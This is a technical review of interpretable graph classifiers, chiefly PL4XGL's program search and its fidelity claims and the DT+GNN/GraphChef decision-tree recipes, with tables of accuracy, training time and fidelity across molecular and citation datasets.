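The four-node example shows how this can happen. In the first round of the bottom-up search, no edit raises the score above 1/2 but several keep it there, so the search must break a tie. Suppose it removes the variable for $v_2$ instead of the one for $v_3$. That also removes the edge from $v_2$ to $v_1$, which no later edit can restore. The search can then remove the other two variables and the upper bound on the target. This leaves "a node with a value of at least 1.2", which matches only $v_1$ and scores 1/2. The one remaining edit leads to `node x`, which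 scores 2/5, so the search stops with a program that lacks the edge that explains both nodes.

Top-down search gets stuck when an improvement takes two edits at once. In BA-Shapes, the artificial network with houses attached, every node has a neighbour. If the software stores each link in both directions, "a node with a neighbour" matches exactly the same nodes as "a node", so the score doesn't change and the search rejects the edit. A second edit restricting the neighbour's degree might have raised the score, but the search never tries it, so its programs can describe only the target node's own degree.

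The tops and bottoms of the houses both have two links, so a program of this kind can't tell them apart. About 80 of the 700 nodes are tops, so a classifier that labelled every top as a bottom would get roughly 11% of the nodes wrong. PL4XGL's accuracy with single edits was 90%, which is consistent with this.

### Looking several edits ahead

One remedy is to let each step consider programs that are up to $k$ edits away. Jeon and colleagues tested this on their two artificial datasets:

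| Edits per step ($k$) | BA-Shapes: accuracy (%) | BA-Shapes: training (seconds) | Tree-Cycles: accuracy (%) | Tree-Cycles: training (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 70.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 95.7 | 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 95.7 | 8 | 100 | 5 |
| 4 | 94.2 | 19 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 95.7 | 39 | 98.8 | 20 |
| 6 | 95.7 | 100 | 98.8 | 63 |
| 7 | 95.7 | 392 | 98.8 | 108 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 1,845 | 98.8 | 1,492 |

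Going from one edit to two improved accuracy a lot, especially on Tree-Cycles, where it rose from 70.4% to 100%. Two edits are enough to add a neighbour and restrict it in the same step. More edits did not improve accuracy further, and the search time grew exponentially.

From $k = 5$ onwards, accuracy on Tree-Cycles fell to 98.8%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the larger search found programs that fit accidents of the training data. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the test set has only about 88 nodes, so the whole drop comes from one node.

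The bigger problem is running time on real datasets. Jeon and colleagues allowed three edits ($k = 3$) on the artificial datasets but only one ($k = 1$) on the ten real ones, because $k = 2$ exceeded their two-day limit. All the programs for real datasets therefore come from the setting that did worst in this experiment.

The same problem may arise on citation networks as on BA-Shapes. If the software stores each citation in both directions and every paper has at least one, a single-edit search on Cora could never add a neighbouring paper, and its programs would use only the words in the target paper. Jeon and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on citation networks to the limits of GDL. If so, the search is also a cause, because it would ignore the citations that GDL can describe.

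### Training times

Training is slow even with single edits. The table shows times in minutes from the 2024 paper. The last column shows how long SubgraphX took to explain a network's predictions on the test set. The networks classified each test set in about 0.1 minutes.

| Dataset | PL4XGL: training | Network: training | PL4XGL: classification | SubgraphX: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 12.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.4 |
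| BBBP | 34.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 160.0 |
| BACE | 60.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 141.1 |
| HIV | unfinished after 2 days | 12.2 | – | 2,887.8 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4,756.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Wisconsin | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 69.3 |
| Cora | 61.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | unfinished after 4 days |
| Citeseer | 245.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | unfinished after 4 days |
| Pubmed | 2,702.9 | 0.6 | 17.0 | unfinished after 4 days |

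PL4XGL took about 60 times as long as the network to train on MUTAG, and about 4,500 times as long on Pubmed, where it finished three hours before the time limit. PL4XGL, which is written in Python, ran on a 64-core processor, while the networks ran on a graphics card.

A MUTAG molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds makes a starting program with 38 descriptions and 76 interval ends, so the first step has 114 possible edits. Each accepted edit removes at least one of these, so a search scores at most 6,555 candidates. To score each one, PL4XGL has to match it against all 150 or so training molecules. By this rough count, one search takes up to nearly a million matching tests, and the whole training set takes up to about 150 million. Searches usually stop well before this limit, but MUTAG is also the easy case, with one number per atom. BBBP has nine numbers per atom and three per bond, so the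 first step for an average molecule there has over 600 possible edits.

A larger training set requires more searches, and each candidate has to be tested against more items, so training time should grow roughly with the square of the number of items. Pubmed has 7.3 times as many papers as Cora and took 44 times as long, a little less than the 53 times this rule predicts. HIV has 20 times as many molecules as BBBP, of about the same size, so by the same rule it would have needed well over a week. A slightly longer time limit therefore wouldn't have helped.

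Classification is also slow because PL4XGL keeps a program for every training item. On Pubmed, this means trying up to about 15,800 programs on each of nearly 2,000 test papers. On MUTAG, only 5% of the learned programs ever determined a prediction, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that learning and keeping only the essential ones would greatly reduce the time spent on both learning and classification.

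### How much faster than explaining a network?

In the 2024 paper, Jeon and colleagues weigh these search times against the time saved by not needing a separate explanation tool. They report that PL4XGL was at least 35 times faster for classification and explanation combined. The minimum comes from BACE, where PL4XGL took 4.0 minutes and the network with SubgraphX took 141.2, and from Tree-Cycles, where the times were 0.1 and 3.5 minutes. The difference was much larger on BA-Shapes, where SubgraphX needed more than three days for about 70 nodes.

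The figure excludes training time. With training included, PL4XGL still took about half as long as the network with SubgraphX on BACE. On MUTAG, it was slower, taking 12.4 minutes compared with 8.7.

The larger weakness of the claim is that it relies on a comparison with SubgraphX, which is very slow. SubgraphX scores every possible deletion at each step, and each score takes 200 runs of the network. A single descent from 25 atoms to five can take 62,000 runs, and each explanation takes 20 descents. In the original tests, Yuan and colleagues measured 78 seconds per molecule for SubgraphX, 16 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer, which first needed 362 seconds of training.

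The gaps were wider in later measurements. In *L2XGNN* (2022), SubgraphX took 25,585 seconds on a test set of 223 molecules, and GNNExplainer took 529. In *EiG-Search* (2024), which introduced a faster explanation method of the same name, SubgraphX averaged 420 seconds per molecule on Mutagenicity, compared with 1.44 for GNNExplainer and 0.14 for EiG-Search.

At that last speed, explaining the 434 or so test molecules in Mutagenicity would take about a minute. Jeon and colleagues report in the ProgNet paper that PL4XGL takes 27 minutes just to classify them. The two timings come from different machines, but hardware is unlikely to account for a 27-fold difference. PL4XGL therefore has no speed advantage over a fast explanation tool, even when training time is excluded.

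The ProgNet paper also includes a stronger competitor, GSAT, a neural network that picks out the important edges as it makes each prediction. The paper's figures below are again in minutes. "Mining" is the search for programs, and the totals cover training, classification and explanation.

| Dataset | Mining | PL4XGL: total | Network with SubgraphX: total | GSAT: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTC | 1.5 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
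| MUTAG | 4.1 | 4.3 | 60.4 | 1.0 |
| BBBP | 8.9 | 9.8 | 161.2 | 3.1 |
| BACE | 14.3 | 18.3 | 136.3 | 2.7 |
| NCI1 | 13.5 | 58.0 | 551.3 | 5.8 |
| PROTEINS | 74.1 | 74.4 | 419.1 | 2.1 |
| BA-2Motifs | 210.7 | 211.0 | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 273.1 | 300.4 | 604.8 | 6.7 |

GSAT was fastest on all eight datasets. On Mutagenicity it finished everything in under seven minutes, while PL4XGL's mining alone took about 273. PL4XGL was still faster than SubgraphX on seven of the eight datasets, though only twice as fast on Mutagenicity. There, PL4XGL's total time, including mining, drops below SubgraphX's after about 200 explained molecules. It never drops below GSAT's, since GSAT is also faster per molecule. PL4XGL's extra hours of mining do give perfect fidelity, which neither GSAT nor SubgraphX can guarantee.

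Since 2024, mining times for MUTAG, BBBP and BACE have fallen to between a quarter and a third of what they were, on the same model of processor. The ProgNet paper doesn't explain why. It also doesn't explain why mining took 20 times as long on Mutagenicity as on NCI1, although the two datasets have nearly the same number of molecules, of nearly the same size. On NCI1, classifying the test set took three times as long as mining the programs. Perhaps the searches on NCI1 stopped early and left large programs, which are quick to find but slow to match. Whatever the reason, dataset size is a poor guide to mining time, and the estimate for HIV above could be far off.

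Jeon and colleagues call mining the main bottleneck of ProgNet, which selects a small vocabulary from the mined programs. On most datasets, the selection needs no more than 20% of them to match as many test graphs as the full set, so they suggest that mining only those programs would cut mining time by about 80%. However, it is hard to know which programs those are before mining them. An obvious approach would be to skip any training graph that an earlier program matches with a high score, but the searches would then depend on one another, so running them on 64 cores would save less time. Even a full 80% saving would leave about 55 minutes of mining on Mutagenicity, eight times GSAT's total time.

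## Predicting with the single best program

After the searches, PL4XGL has a collection of programs, each with a label and a quality score. To classify a new graph or node, it finds every program that matches and picks the one with the highest score. That program's label becomes the prediction, and the program is the explanation.

### The prediction rule

Jeon and colleagues define a model $M$ as a set of triples $(\ell, P, \psi)$, each made up of a label, a program and its score. For an input $c$, PL4XGL returns

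$$\arg\max_{(\ell, P, \psi) \in M \,:\, c \in [\![P]\!]} \psi$$

which is the highest-scoring triple whose program matches $c$. Some inputs match none of the learned programs, so the model also contains a catch-all. This is the most general program, with a score of 0 and a fixed label. The paper leaves the choice of that label open.

The paper's running example has two learned programs for nodes. Program A has label 1 and a score of 0.9, and matches any node with a predecessor whose value is between 0 and 0.5. Program B has label 2 and a score of 0.8, and matches any node with a successor whose value is between 0.2 and 0.7. The catch-all has label 1. Now take a new chain of three nodes, $u \to v \to w$, with values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4:

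- Node $u$ has no predecessor, so A fails. Its successor has the value 0.6, so B matches, and $u$ gets label 2.
- Node $v$ matches both programs. A has the higher score, so $v$ gets label 1.
- Node $w$ has a predecessor with the value 0.6, which is too high for A, and no successor. Only the catch-all matches, so $w$ gets label 1.

The highest-scoring program alone determines the predicted label. If one program with a score of 0.90 points to label 1 and fifty programs with scores of 0.89 point to label 2, the prediction is label 1, even though a gap that small could easily be an accident of the training data.

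The catch-all is seldom needed, at least on one large dataset. In the ProgNet paper, Jeon and colleagues found that a selection of the mined programs matched 99% of the test molecules in Mutagenicity, so at most 1% would fall to the catch-all when the full set is used.

### A decision list

Sorting the programs by score gives an equivalent way to run the model. Start at the top, test each program in turn, and stop at the first match:

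```
if A matches:        label 1
else if B matches:   label 2
else:                label 1
```

Computer scientists call this a decision list. The ProgNet paper describes PL4XGL as "conceptually" a decision tree with programs as features. The two descriptions are consistent, because a decision list is a decision tree in which every "yes" branch leads directly to a prediction.

The list form shows that the printed explanation is incomplete. Node $u$ got label 2 because B matched *and A did not*, but PL4XGL shows the user only B. For a prediction made by the 60th program in a list, up to 59 failed matches are also part of the reason. Only the failures of programs with a different label matter, because a match higher up with the same label would have left the prediction unchanged. The rule that the model applied is therefore not just "this molecule contains the pattern" but also that the molecule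 lacks certain other patterns. This second condition lets a ranked list express conditions that no single GDL program can.

### Measuring fidelity and sparsity

SubgraphX explains a prediction with a subgraph and PL4XGL with a program, so a comparison needs a common format. Jeon and colleagues turn each program into a subgraph by taking one valuation that satisfies it and keeping the nodes it uses, along with all the edges between them. They then compute two scores over the $N$ explained predictions. The first is

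$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i^{\,m_i} = y_i] \Big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction for the full graph, $\hat{y}_i^{\,m_i}$ is its prediction when it receives only the explanation subgraph $m_i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the 2024 paper, $y_i$ is the original prediction, so the first term is always 1. Fidelity is therefore the share of predictions that change when the model receives only $m_i$.

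Jeon and Park use the same formula but let $y_i$ be the correct label, so it measures the drop in accuracy. If ten correct predictions become wrong and ten wrong ones become correct, the score is 0 even though twenty predictions changed. PL4XGL gets 0 under both definitions, but other methods can get a different score under each.

The second score is

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

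where $k_i$ is the number of nodes in the explanation and $n_i$ the number in the original graph. For node classification in a single large graph, almost any explanation would look tiny by this measure. Jeon and colleagues therefore count only the nodes near the target, within two links in the web-page graphs and three in the artificial ones.

Neither fidelity nor sparsity means much alone, because an explanation that consists of the entire graph has a perfect fidelity of 0 but also a sparsity of 0.

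This kind of fidelity tests whether the explanation is sufficient for the prediction. Another kind tests whether the explanation is necessary, by deleting it and checking whether the prediction changes. The ProgNet paper rejects the second test for programs because a pattern can occur in several places, and deleting one occurrence leaves the others. This is a fair objection to the metric, but it also means that a highlighted group of atoms may be dispensable. If a chemist removed the group from the molecule, the same program could match elsewhere and give the same label.

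### Why the score is always zero

Jeon and colleagues prove that if PL4XGL gives a graph $G$ a label and offers program $P$ as the explanation, it gives the same label to every subgraph $H$ made from a valuation that satisfies $P$.

1. $P$ matches $H$. The valuation uses only nodes that are in $H$, the edges it needs are there too, and no feature has changed.
2. Every program that matches $H$ also matches $G$. This is the monotonicity of GDL: putting back the missing nodes and edges can't undo a match.
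3. The programs that match $H$ are therefore some or all of those that match $G$, and $P$ is among them. $P$ had the highest score in the larger group, so it has the highest score in the smaller one.

In the chain above, the explanation for $v$ is the pair $u \to v$. Without $w$, program B no longer matches $v$, but B was not the program selected for $v$ anyway. The same argument works for all node predictions, as long as the valuation maps the target variable to the node being predicted.

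Step 3 needs a condition when two programs tie. Ties are easy to produce because the score depends on only two counts and a constant. Every program that matches ten training items without a mistake scores $10/(10+\epsilon)$, whatever its label. Suppose $P$ ties with a program $Q$ that has a different label, and both match $G$. If PL4XGL breaks ties by a fixed order, such as position in the list, the theorem holds, because $Q$ may stop matching when the graph shrinks to $H$ but can't move ahead of $P$. If it breaks ties at random, or by some property of the input, the predicted label could change. The definition specifies only "argmax", so the guarantee depends on how the software breaks ties.

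The proof also requires nodes to keep their original features in $H$. In the artificial datasets, where the feature is the number of links, a node with 12 links that keeps only one in $H$ must still have a feature value of 12, or the program will stop matching.

For graph classification, the catch-all program has no node variables, so its subgraph is empty. Under the two formulas, this empty explanation has perfect fidelity and sparsity, but the user learns from it only that no other program matched.

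### The comparison with SubgraphX

In the 2024 paper, Jeon and colleagues ran SubgraphX with explanation sizes from 5 to 40 nodes when explaining graph classifications and from 1 to 30 when explaining node classifications. PL4XGL had better fidelity on all eight datasets where both methods finished. Its explanations kept about 21% of the nodes on average. On the citation networks, where SubgraphX ran out of time, PL4XGL's explanations kept 18% of the nodes for Cora, 34% for Citeseer and 8% for Pubmed.

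The ProgNet paper repeats the comparison on eight graph classification datasets and adds two more rivals: OrphicX, another post-hoc tool, and GSAT, the network that picks out important edges as it predicts. The researchers set all three to produce subgraphs of about the same size as PL4XGL's. PL4XGL's fidelity was 0 throughout. The others scored as follows (lower is better):

| Dataset | SubgraphX | OrphicX | GSAT |
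|---|---|---|---|
| PTC | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| NCI1 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| BBBP | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| BACE | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| MUTAG | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| PROTEINS | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Some of these scores are very poor. All the datasets have two classes, so a score of 0.5 means the network's answer on the fragment matches its original answer about as often as random guessing would. On PROTEINS, all three scored below 0.5.

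But a bad fidelity score may mean either that the tool picked the wrong part of the graph, or that it picked the right part and the network handles small fragments badly. The score doesn't show which. PL4XGL avoids the second problem because its programs don't respond to missing atoms.

This can matter a lot, as on BA-2Motifs, where the shapes that determine the labels have five nodes and PL4XGL's programs have four. Four are enough for PL4XGL because each node's feature is its number of links, which reveals some of what lies outside the pattern. A rival limited to about four nodes can't show its network the whole shape. OrphicX and GSAT scored 0.48 and 0.52, with little variation between runs. These scores add up to exactly 1, as would be expected if one network labelled every fragment as the first class and the other labelled every fragment as the second. Yet GSAT correctly highlights the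 five-node shape in the paper's examples, so its score probably reflects the size limit more than its explanations.

The sparsity score favours PL4XGL for a similar reason. It counts only three nodes for the BA-Shapes program whose end nodes need at least 12 links each, but anyone checking the claim by hand has to count more than 20 links.

None of this rescues SubgraphX on the main point. PL4XGL's explanation is always enough to reproduce its prediction, and SubgraphX's often isn't.

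### What zero fidelity leaves open

The proof does not use training data or correct labels. It holds for any set of GDL programs with any scores, including programs written at random. Jeon's 2025 lecture slides include a model of the usual form that mislabels all four nodes in a small graph. Its accuracy is 0%, but its fidelity is perfect by the theorem.

A fidelity score can also be close to 0 when the fragment explains nothing. On HIV, SubgraphX's fidelity scores in the 2024 paper are all below about 0.02. About 96% of the molecules in that dataset are inactive, so a network that predicts "inactive" nearly every time will make the same prediction for nearly any fragment.

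Zero fidelity is no evidence that the program describes the real cause of the label either. Usually nobody can check this, but in Tree-Cycles the cause is a planted six-node ring. The program that PL4XGL displays for the nodes in these rings describes a node next to a node with at most two links, which is next to another node with at most two links, but it doesn't require the nodes to form a ring. This works well on Tree-Cycles, where the nodes outside the rings belong to a branching tree, but the program would also match nodes in a long unbranched chain, which contains no ring. SubgraphX highlighted the ring itself when explaining a network on the same dataset.

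So PL4XGL found a shortcut. A reader who knows what the label is supposed to mean can spot it in the program in seconds. The network may well be using a shortcut too, but the ring that SubgraphX highlighted doesn't show whether it is. Jeon and Park warn in their ethics statement that learned programs may capture spurious correlations and lead to harmful outcomes.

### Reading the MUTAG program

On MUTAG, a single program classified 45% of the test molecules, all correctly. Across the whole dataset, its precision is 100% and its recall, the share of mutagenic molecules it matches, is 77%.

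These figures are less reliable than they look, partly because the precision and recall cover the whole dataset, including the training molecules on which the search maximised the score. The test set is also small, with about 20 molecules, so 45% of it is about nine. Even with nine correct answers out of nine, the true precision could still be as low as about 72%, at 95% confidence.

The program describes a molecule that contains nine atoms joined in a particular shape. The atom at one position must be carbon, and the other eight can be any element. The bonds at certain positions must be aromatic, and the rest can be of any type.

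Jeon and colleagues "guess" that the program captures a key pattern behind mutagenicity. The ProgNet paper, which prints what appears to be the same program, goes further and links it to parts of two known signs of mutagenicity, carbon rings and NO₂ groups. This reading relies on where the program matched in one molecule, but the program itself requires neither nitrogen nor oxygen. The MUTAG compounds come from a 1991 study by Debnath and colleagues of aromatic and heteroaromatic *nitro* compounds, so the presence of an NO₂ group could hardly separate the two classes anyway. The program may instead be picking up the size or layout of the ring system. A chemist could investigate that, but would have little to go on besides the shape, because eight of the program's nine atoms are blanks.

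It is also fairly big. Nine atoms are half of an average MUTAG molecule, well above the 21% that explanations keep on average.

A second MUTAG program in the 2024 paper has seven atoms. Four can be any element, one must be nitrogen, one can be anything but carbon, and one can be anything but carbon or nitrogen. In the molecule shown, the last two matched an oxygen and a chlorine. The program is more informative here than a highlighted subgraph, which would not show whether the chlorine matters. The program shows that oxygen, fluorine, iodine or bromine would also have matched. But the condition "anything but carbon or nitrogen" results from the arbitrary numbering of the elements, and a chemist would be unlikely to choose it.

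### Reading the whole model

A user can understand one prediction by reading one program, but has to read the whole list to know what the model will do on new molecules. With one program per training item, the list can hold up to about 150 programs for MUTAG, 1,600 for BBBP and 3,500 for Mutagenicity. Different searches can end at the same program, which shortens the list by an unknown amount.

Only 5% of the programs decided the test predictions on MUTAG. That is seven or eight programs, a reasonable number to ask a chemist to read. But each test molecule uses exactly one program, so the 20 test molecules could have used at most 20 programs, or 13%. A larger test set would probably have used some of the others. A reader also can't ignore the remaining 95%, because any of them with a high enough score could decide the prediction for the next molecule.

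Node features also make programs longer. In the web-page graphs, each node has 1,703 features, one for each word, so a node description formally contains 1,703 intervals and a three-node program contains 5,109. Top-down search starts with every interval unlimited and narrows one at each edit, so a program reached in ten edits restricts at most ten words. Software can hide the other intervals, which could leave a readable description such as "a page that contains this word and links to a page without that one".

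Bottom-up search, which PL4XGL uses for molecules, has the opposite tendency. It starts with every feature fixed, so the program keeps any restriction the search hasn't removed when it stops, even if it isn't needed. On BBBP, a nine-atom program has 81 intervals for the atoms alone. Sparsity counts only nodes, so a one-node program that restricts forty words scores the same as one that restricts a single word.

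### Evidence from human subjects

Studies of whether simple, visible models help people have so far had disappointing results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its workings or only its output.

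Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, as advocates of readable models promise. But they didn't follow its advice more closely, and seeing the workings made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suggest that the extra detail overloaded them.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) studied two public-policy problems. They asked people to predict a model's output and identify its most important feature, and found that supposedly interpretable models were no easier to understand than black boxes. They too suspect that more information about a model can confuse people.

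In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found that people reasoned faster and more accurately about unordered sets of rules than about decision lists. To apply the fifth rule in a list, a reader has to remember that the first four failed. PL4XGL's users would face the same difficulty with rules drawn as molecules, because checking that a nine-atom pattern does not occur means searching the whole molecule by eye.

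These studies used tabular data, so their results may not carry over to graphs. A chemist, who reads molecular structures every day, might find a pattern of atoms easier to use than a list of coefficients. The closest evidence on graphs comes from Cedro and Martens (2024), who surveyed machine learning researchers and practitioners about GraphXAIN, a method that turns explanations of GNNs into written narratives. Respondents rated the narratives as more understandable and convincing, and 95% considered them a valuable addition. But people can rate an explanation highly and still be unable to predict the model's output.

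For graph programs, there seems to be no study of either kind. Jeon and Park ran no user studies. The ProgNet paper calls its programs "human-interpretable" but lists among its limitations that neither users nor experts have tested the claim. The 2024 paper measured cost, fidelity, sparsity and accuracy, none of which requires a human reader. An experiment like the one on apartments would be easy enough to set up. Researchers could show chemists the programs and some new molecules, ask what PL4XGL will answer, and then ask whether that answer is right. Mutagenicity would suit the second question because PL4XGL gets 23% of its test molecules wrong, whereas it made no mistakes on MUTAG's.

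## Decision trees and rules in place of network layers

PL4XGL builds its programs by trying one edit after another, and can end up with thousands of programs. Another way to get a readable classifier is to start from a neural network. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) trained a GNN by gradient descent, but restricted it so tightly that a decision tree can replace each of its parts. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question, and the last answer gives the result. *GraphChef* (Müller, Faber and colleagues, 2024) renamed the system and compared it with plain decision trees.

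### Nodes with ten states

In DT+GNN, a node has no vector of real numbers. It is simply in one of at most ten states. An encoder picks the first state from the node's features. In every later layer, the new state depends on the node's current state and on how many of its neighbours are in each state:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{Gumbel}\Big(f\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \textstyle\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\big)\Big)$$

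Here $h_v$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the state, and $f$ is a small neural network. Adding up the neighbours' lists counts how many neighbours are in each state. If a node has three neighbours in states 2, 2 and 5, the sum has a 2 in position 2 and a 1 in position 5. At the end, a decoder picks the label, using the node's states in all the layers to label a node, or the number of nodes in each state to label a whole graph.

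"Gumbel" in the formula stands for the Gumbel-Softmax, a method for training networks that choose between categories. The network $f$ gives each state a score. If the layer simply picked the state with the highest score, a small change in the weights would usually leave the choice unchanged, leaving gradient descent with a gradient of zero. The Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to the scores and converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, with most of the total usually on one state. These numbers change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train the network.

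Müller and colleagues point out that using states does not reduce expressive power in principle, because with enough of them a state can encode any vector. But a vector of 16 numbers with 32 bits each would need $2^{512}$ states, and ten states can hold only about 3.3 bits. Whether ten states are enough depends on the data.

### Swapping each small network for a tree

After training, the researchers run all the training graphs through the network and record the inputs and outputs of each small network. They then fit a decision tree to each record, which is an ordinary classification problem because the outputs are states. The trees replace the neural networks, with one for the encoder, one for each layer and one for the decoder.

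The tree in a layer can test whether a node is in a given state, whether it has more than a certain number of neighbours in a given state, or whether more of its neighbours are in one state than in another. Müller and colleagues added the last type of test because a tree that can only compare a number with a constant needs a long chain of tests to compare two counts. The new type can check in one step for "more oxygen neighbours than chlorine neighbours", which GDL can't express. But the trees still rely on message passing, so unlike GDL they can't distinguish a ring of six identical nodes from two triangles.

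In theory, one could merge all the layers into a single tree, but it might be enormous. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts its worst-case size at around $2^{r^l}$ for $l$ rounds with a tree of depth $r$ in each, which is about 134 million for three rounds and depth 3.

### Reading the recipes

Müller and colleagues call a full set of trees a recipe. Their short recipe for PROTEINS classifies a protein as an enzyme if at most 8 of its nodes are not sheets, or if at most 3 are sheets. Their example protein has 9 nodes that are not sheets and 2 that are, so it fails the first test but passes the second, and the prediction is "enzyme". With two more sheets, it would fail both tests.

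The recipe ignores the edges, so rewiring the protein at random would not change the answer. It also labels every protein with 12 or fewer nodes an enzyme, since nine non-sheets and four sheets require at least 13. A biologist can quickly judge whether that makes sense. Highlighting a pair of sheets would not reveal that the classifier only counts nodes of each type.

The recipe for a set of Reddit threads does use the edges. The nodes are users, an edge means that one replied to the other, and the task is to tell question-and-answer threads from discussions. The trees work as follows:

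1. The first layer sorts users by their number of neighbours: inactive (up to 3), active (4 to 45) or central (46 or more).
2. The second layer marks inactive users with at least two central neighbours. It also marks active and central users with at least one central neighbour and at most two active ones.
3. The decoder predicts "question and answer" if the thread has at least 15 marked users.

A question-and-answer thread looks like a few stars whose outer points are rarely connected to one another. To reach this interpretation, the reader has to work out what each state means and keep track of those definitions from layer to layer, which is manageable with two layers and much harder with four.

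A recipe describes one trained model, and a second model can have quite a different one. In the 2022 paper, the recipe for the same Reddit threads tests for at least 25 neighbours of central users who also interact with others. The two MUTAG recipes also differ. The 2022 version counts the atoms with three neighbours that each have at least two neighbours of their own, and predicts "mutagenic" if there are four or more, with 89% accuracy. The 2024 version requires at least twelve atoms in one state and eight in another, and the second state is a mixture of oxygens, atoms attached to oxygens, and branching points. Two different recipes with similar accuracy can't both be *the* reason why some molecules are mutagenic, although Müller and colleagues present recipes as explanations of a whole dataset.

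The 2022 MUTAG rule is still informative. Nitronaphthalene, with two fused rings, has three such branching atoms: two where the rings join and one where the nitro group attaches. Nitroanthracene, with three fused rings, has five. The rule is therefore close to a test for at least three fused rings. PL4XGL's nine-atom program for MUTAG, with its eight blank atoms, may detect something similar.

On Tree-Cycles, DT+GNN found much the same shortcut as PL4XGL. It looks for nodes whose neighbours have exactly two links and never checks for a ring. On BA-2Motifs, it learned to recognise only the house and labels every other graph a ring. Müller and colleagues can also turn their trees into a heat map of important nodes, but for the ring graphs the heat map highlights the wrong ones. The reason is visible in the trees, which contain no rule for recognising a ring.

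### Accuracy against GIN

Müller and colleagues split each dataset into training and test data in ten different ways and averaged the results. The table combines both papers' figures, in percent. "Plain tree" is a single decision tree without message passing, whose only input for graph classification is the number of nodes of each type. The next column adds information about node degrees. IMDB-B contains networks of film actors, and COLLAB contains networks of scientists.

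| Dataset | Plain tree | Plain tree with degrees | GIN | Ten-state network | Trees | Pruned trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 43 | 86 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Tree-Cycles | 59 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BA-2Motifs | 50 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 83 | 85 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 85 |
| Mutagenicity | 71 | 72 | 81 | 79 | 75 | 74 |
| BBBP | 83 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
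| PROTEINS | 74 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| IMDB-B | 57 | 71 | 69 | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Reddit threads | 75 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 88 | 87 |
| COLLAB | 59 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Cora | – | – | 87 | 82 | 69 | 68 |
| Citeseer | – | – | 77 | 70 | 61 | 61 |
| Pubmed | – | – | 88 | 87 | 85 | 85 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that making the model readable does not reduce accuracy, which is roughly true for most of the graph classification datasets. But on BBBP, PROTEINS, IMDB-B and COLLAB, the plain tree with degrees also comes within two points of GIN or beats it. Because counting works about as well as a GNN on these four datasets, results on them can't show whether Müller and colleagues' trees have kept what makes a GNN useful.

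Mutagenicity and the Reddit threads are better tests. On the Reddit threads, GIN beats the plain tree with degrees by seven points, and the pruned trees keep the whole advantage. On Mutagenicity, GIN's advantage is nine points, and the pruned trees keep only two of them. Converting GIN's vectors to states loses two points, replacing its small networks with trees loses four more, and pruning loses another one. This seven-point loss is far too large to be noise, since the standard deviation over the ten splits is about two points.

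The claim that the trees match GIN on Reddit rests on a comparison with a small and rather unstable GIN. In both papers, its vectors have only 16 numbers per node. On the Reddit threads it averaged 87% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of ten points, so some runs must have gone badly. Xu and colleagues' GIN reached 92.4% on a collection of the same size and kind, although the test procedures may differ.

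Training takes less time than PL4XGL's search. On PROTEINS, one run took five minutes on a laptop, plus a few seconds to fit the trees and a minute or two to prune them. PL4XGL took 74 minutes to mine programs for the same dataset.

### Pruning

Newly fitted trees are too big to read. The five trees for Mutagenicity, for example, contain 375 questions in total. Pruning shrinks them by replacing unnecessary questions with fixed answers.

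It is hard to choose which data to use for the check. On the training data, nearly every question seems useful, including those that only fit chance patterns. The validation set is small, and few or no examples from it reach many branches of the trees, so pruning on it alone removes too much. Müller and colleagues use both sets, removing a question if validation accuracy doesn't drop and training accuracy doesn't fall below validation accuracy. If the trees are still too big, Müller and colleagues keep removing the question whose removal lowers validation accuracy least, until the user decides to stop.

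Each cell in this table gives the test accuracy in percent, followed by the total number of questions:

| Dataset | No pruning | Training set only | Both sets | Both sets, small losses allowed | Validation set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 88 (59) | 86 (19) | 85 (18) | 85 (18) | 83 (7) |
| Mutagenicity | 75 (375) | 76 (154) | 74 (91) | 73 (50) | 73 (56) |
| BBBP | 82 (366) | 84 (88) | 83 (46) | 82 (31) | 79 (8) |
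| PROTEINS | 71 (206) | 72 (12) | 71 (9) | 71 (9) | 70 (8) |
| Reddit threads | 88 (248) | 88 (53) | 87 (49) | 87 (38) | 85 (28) |
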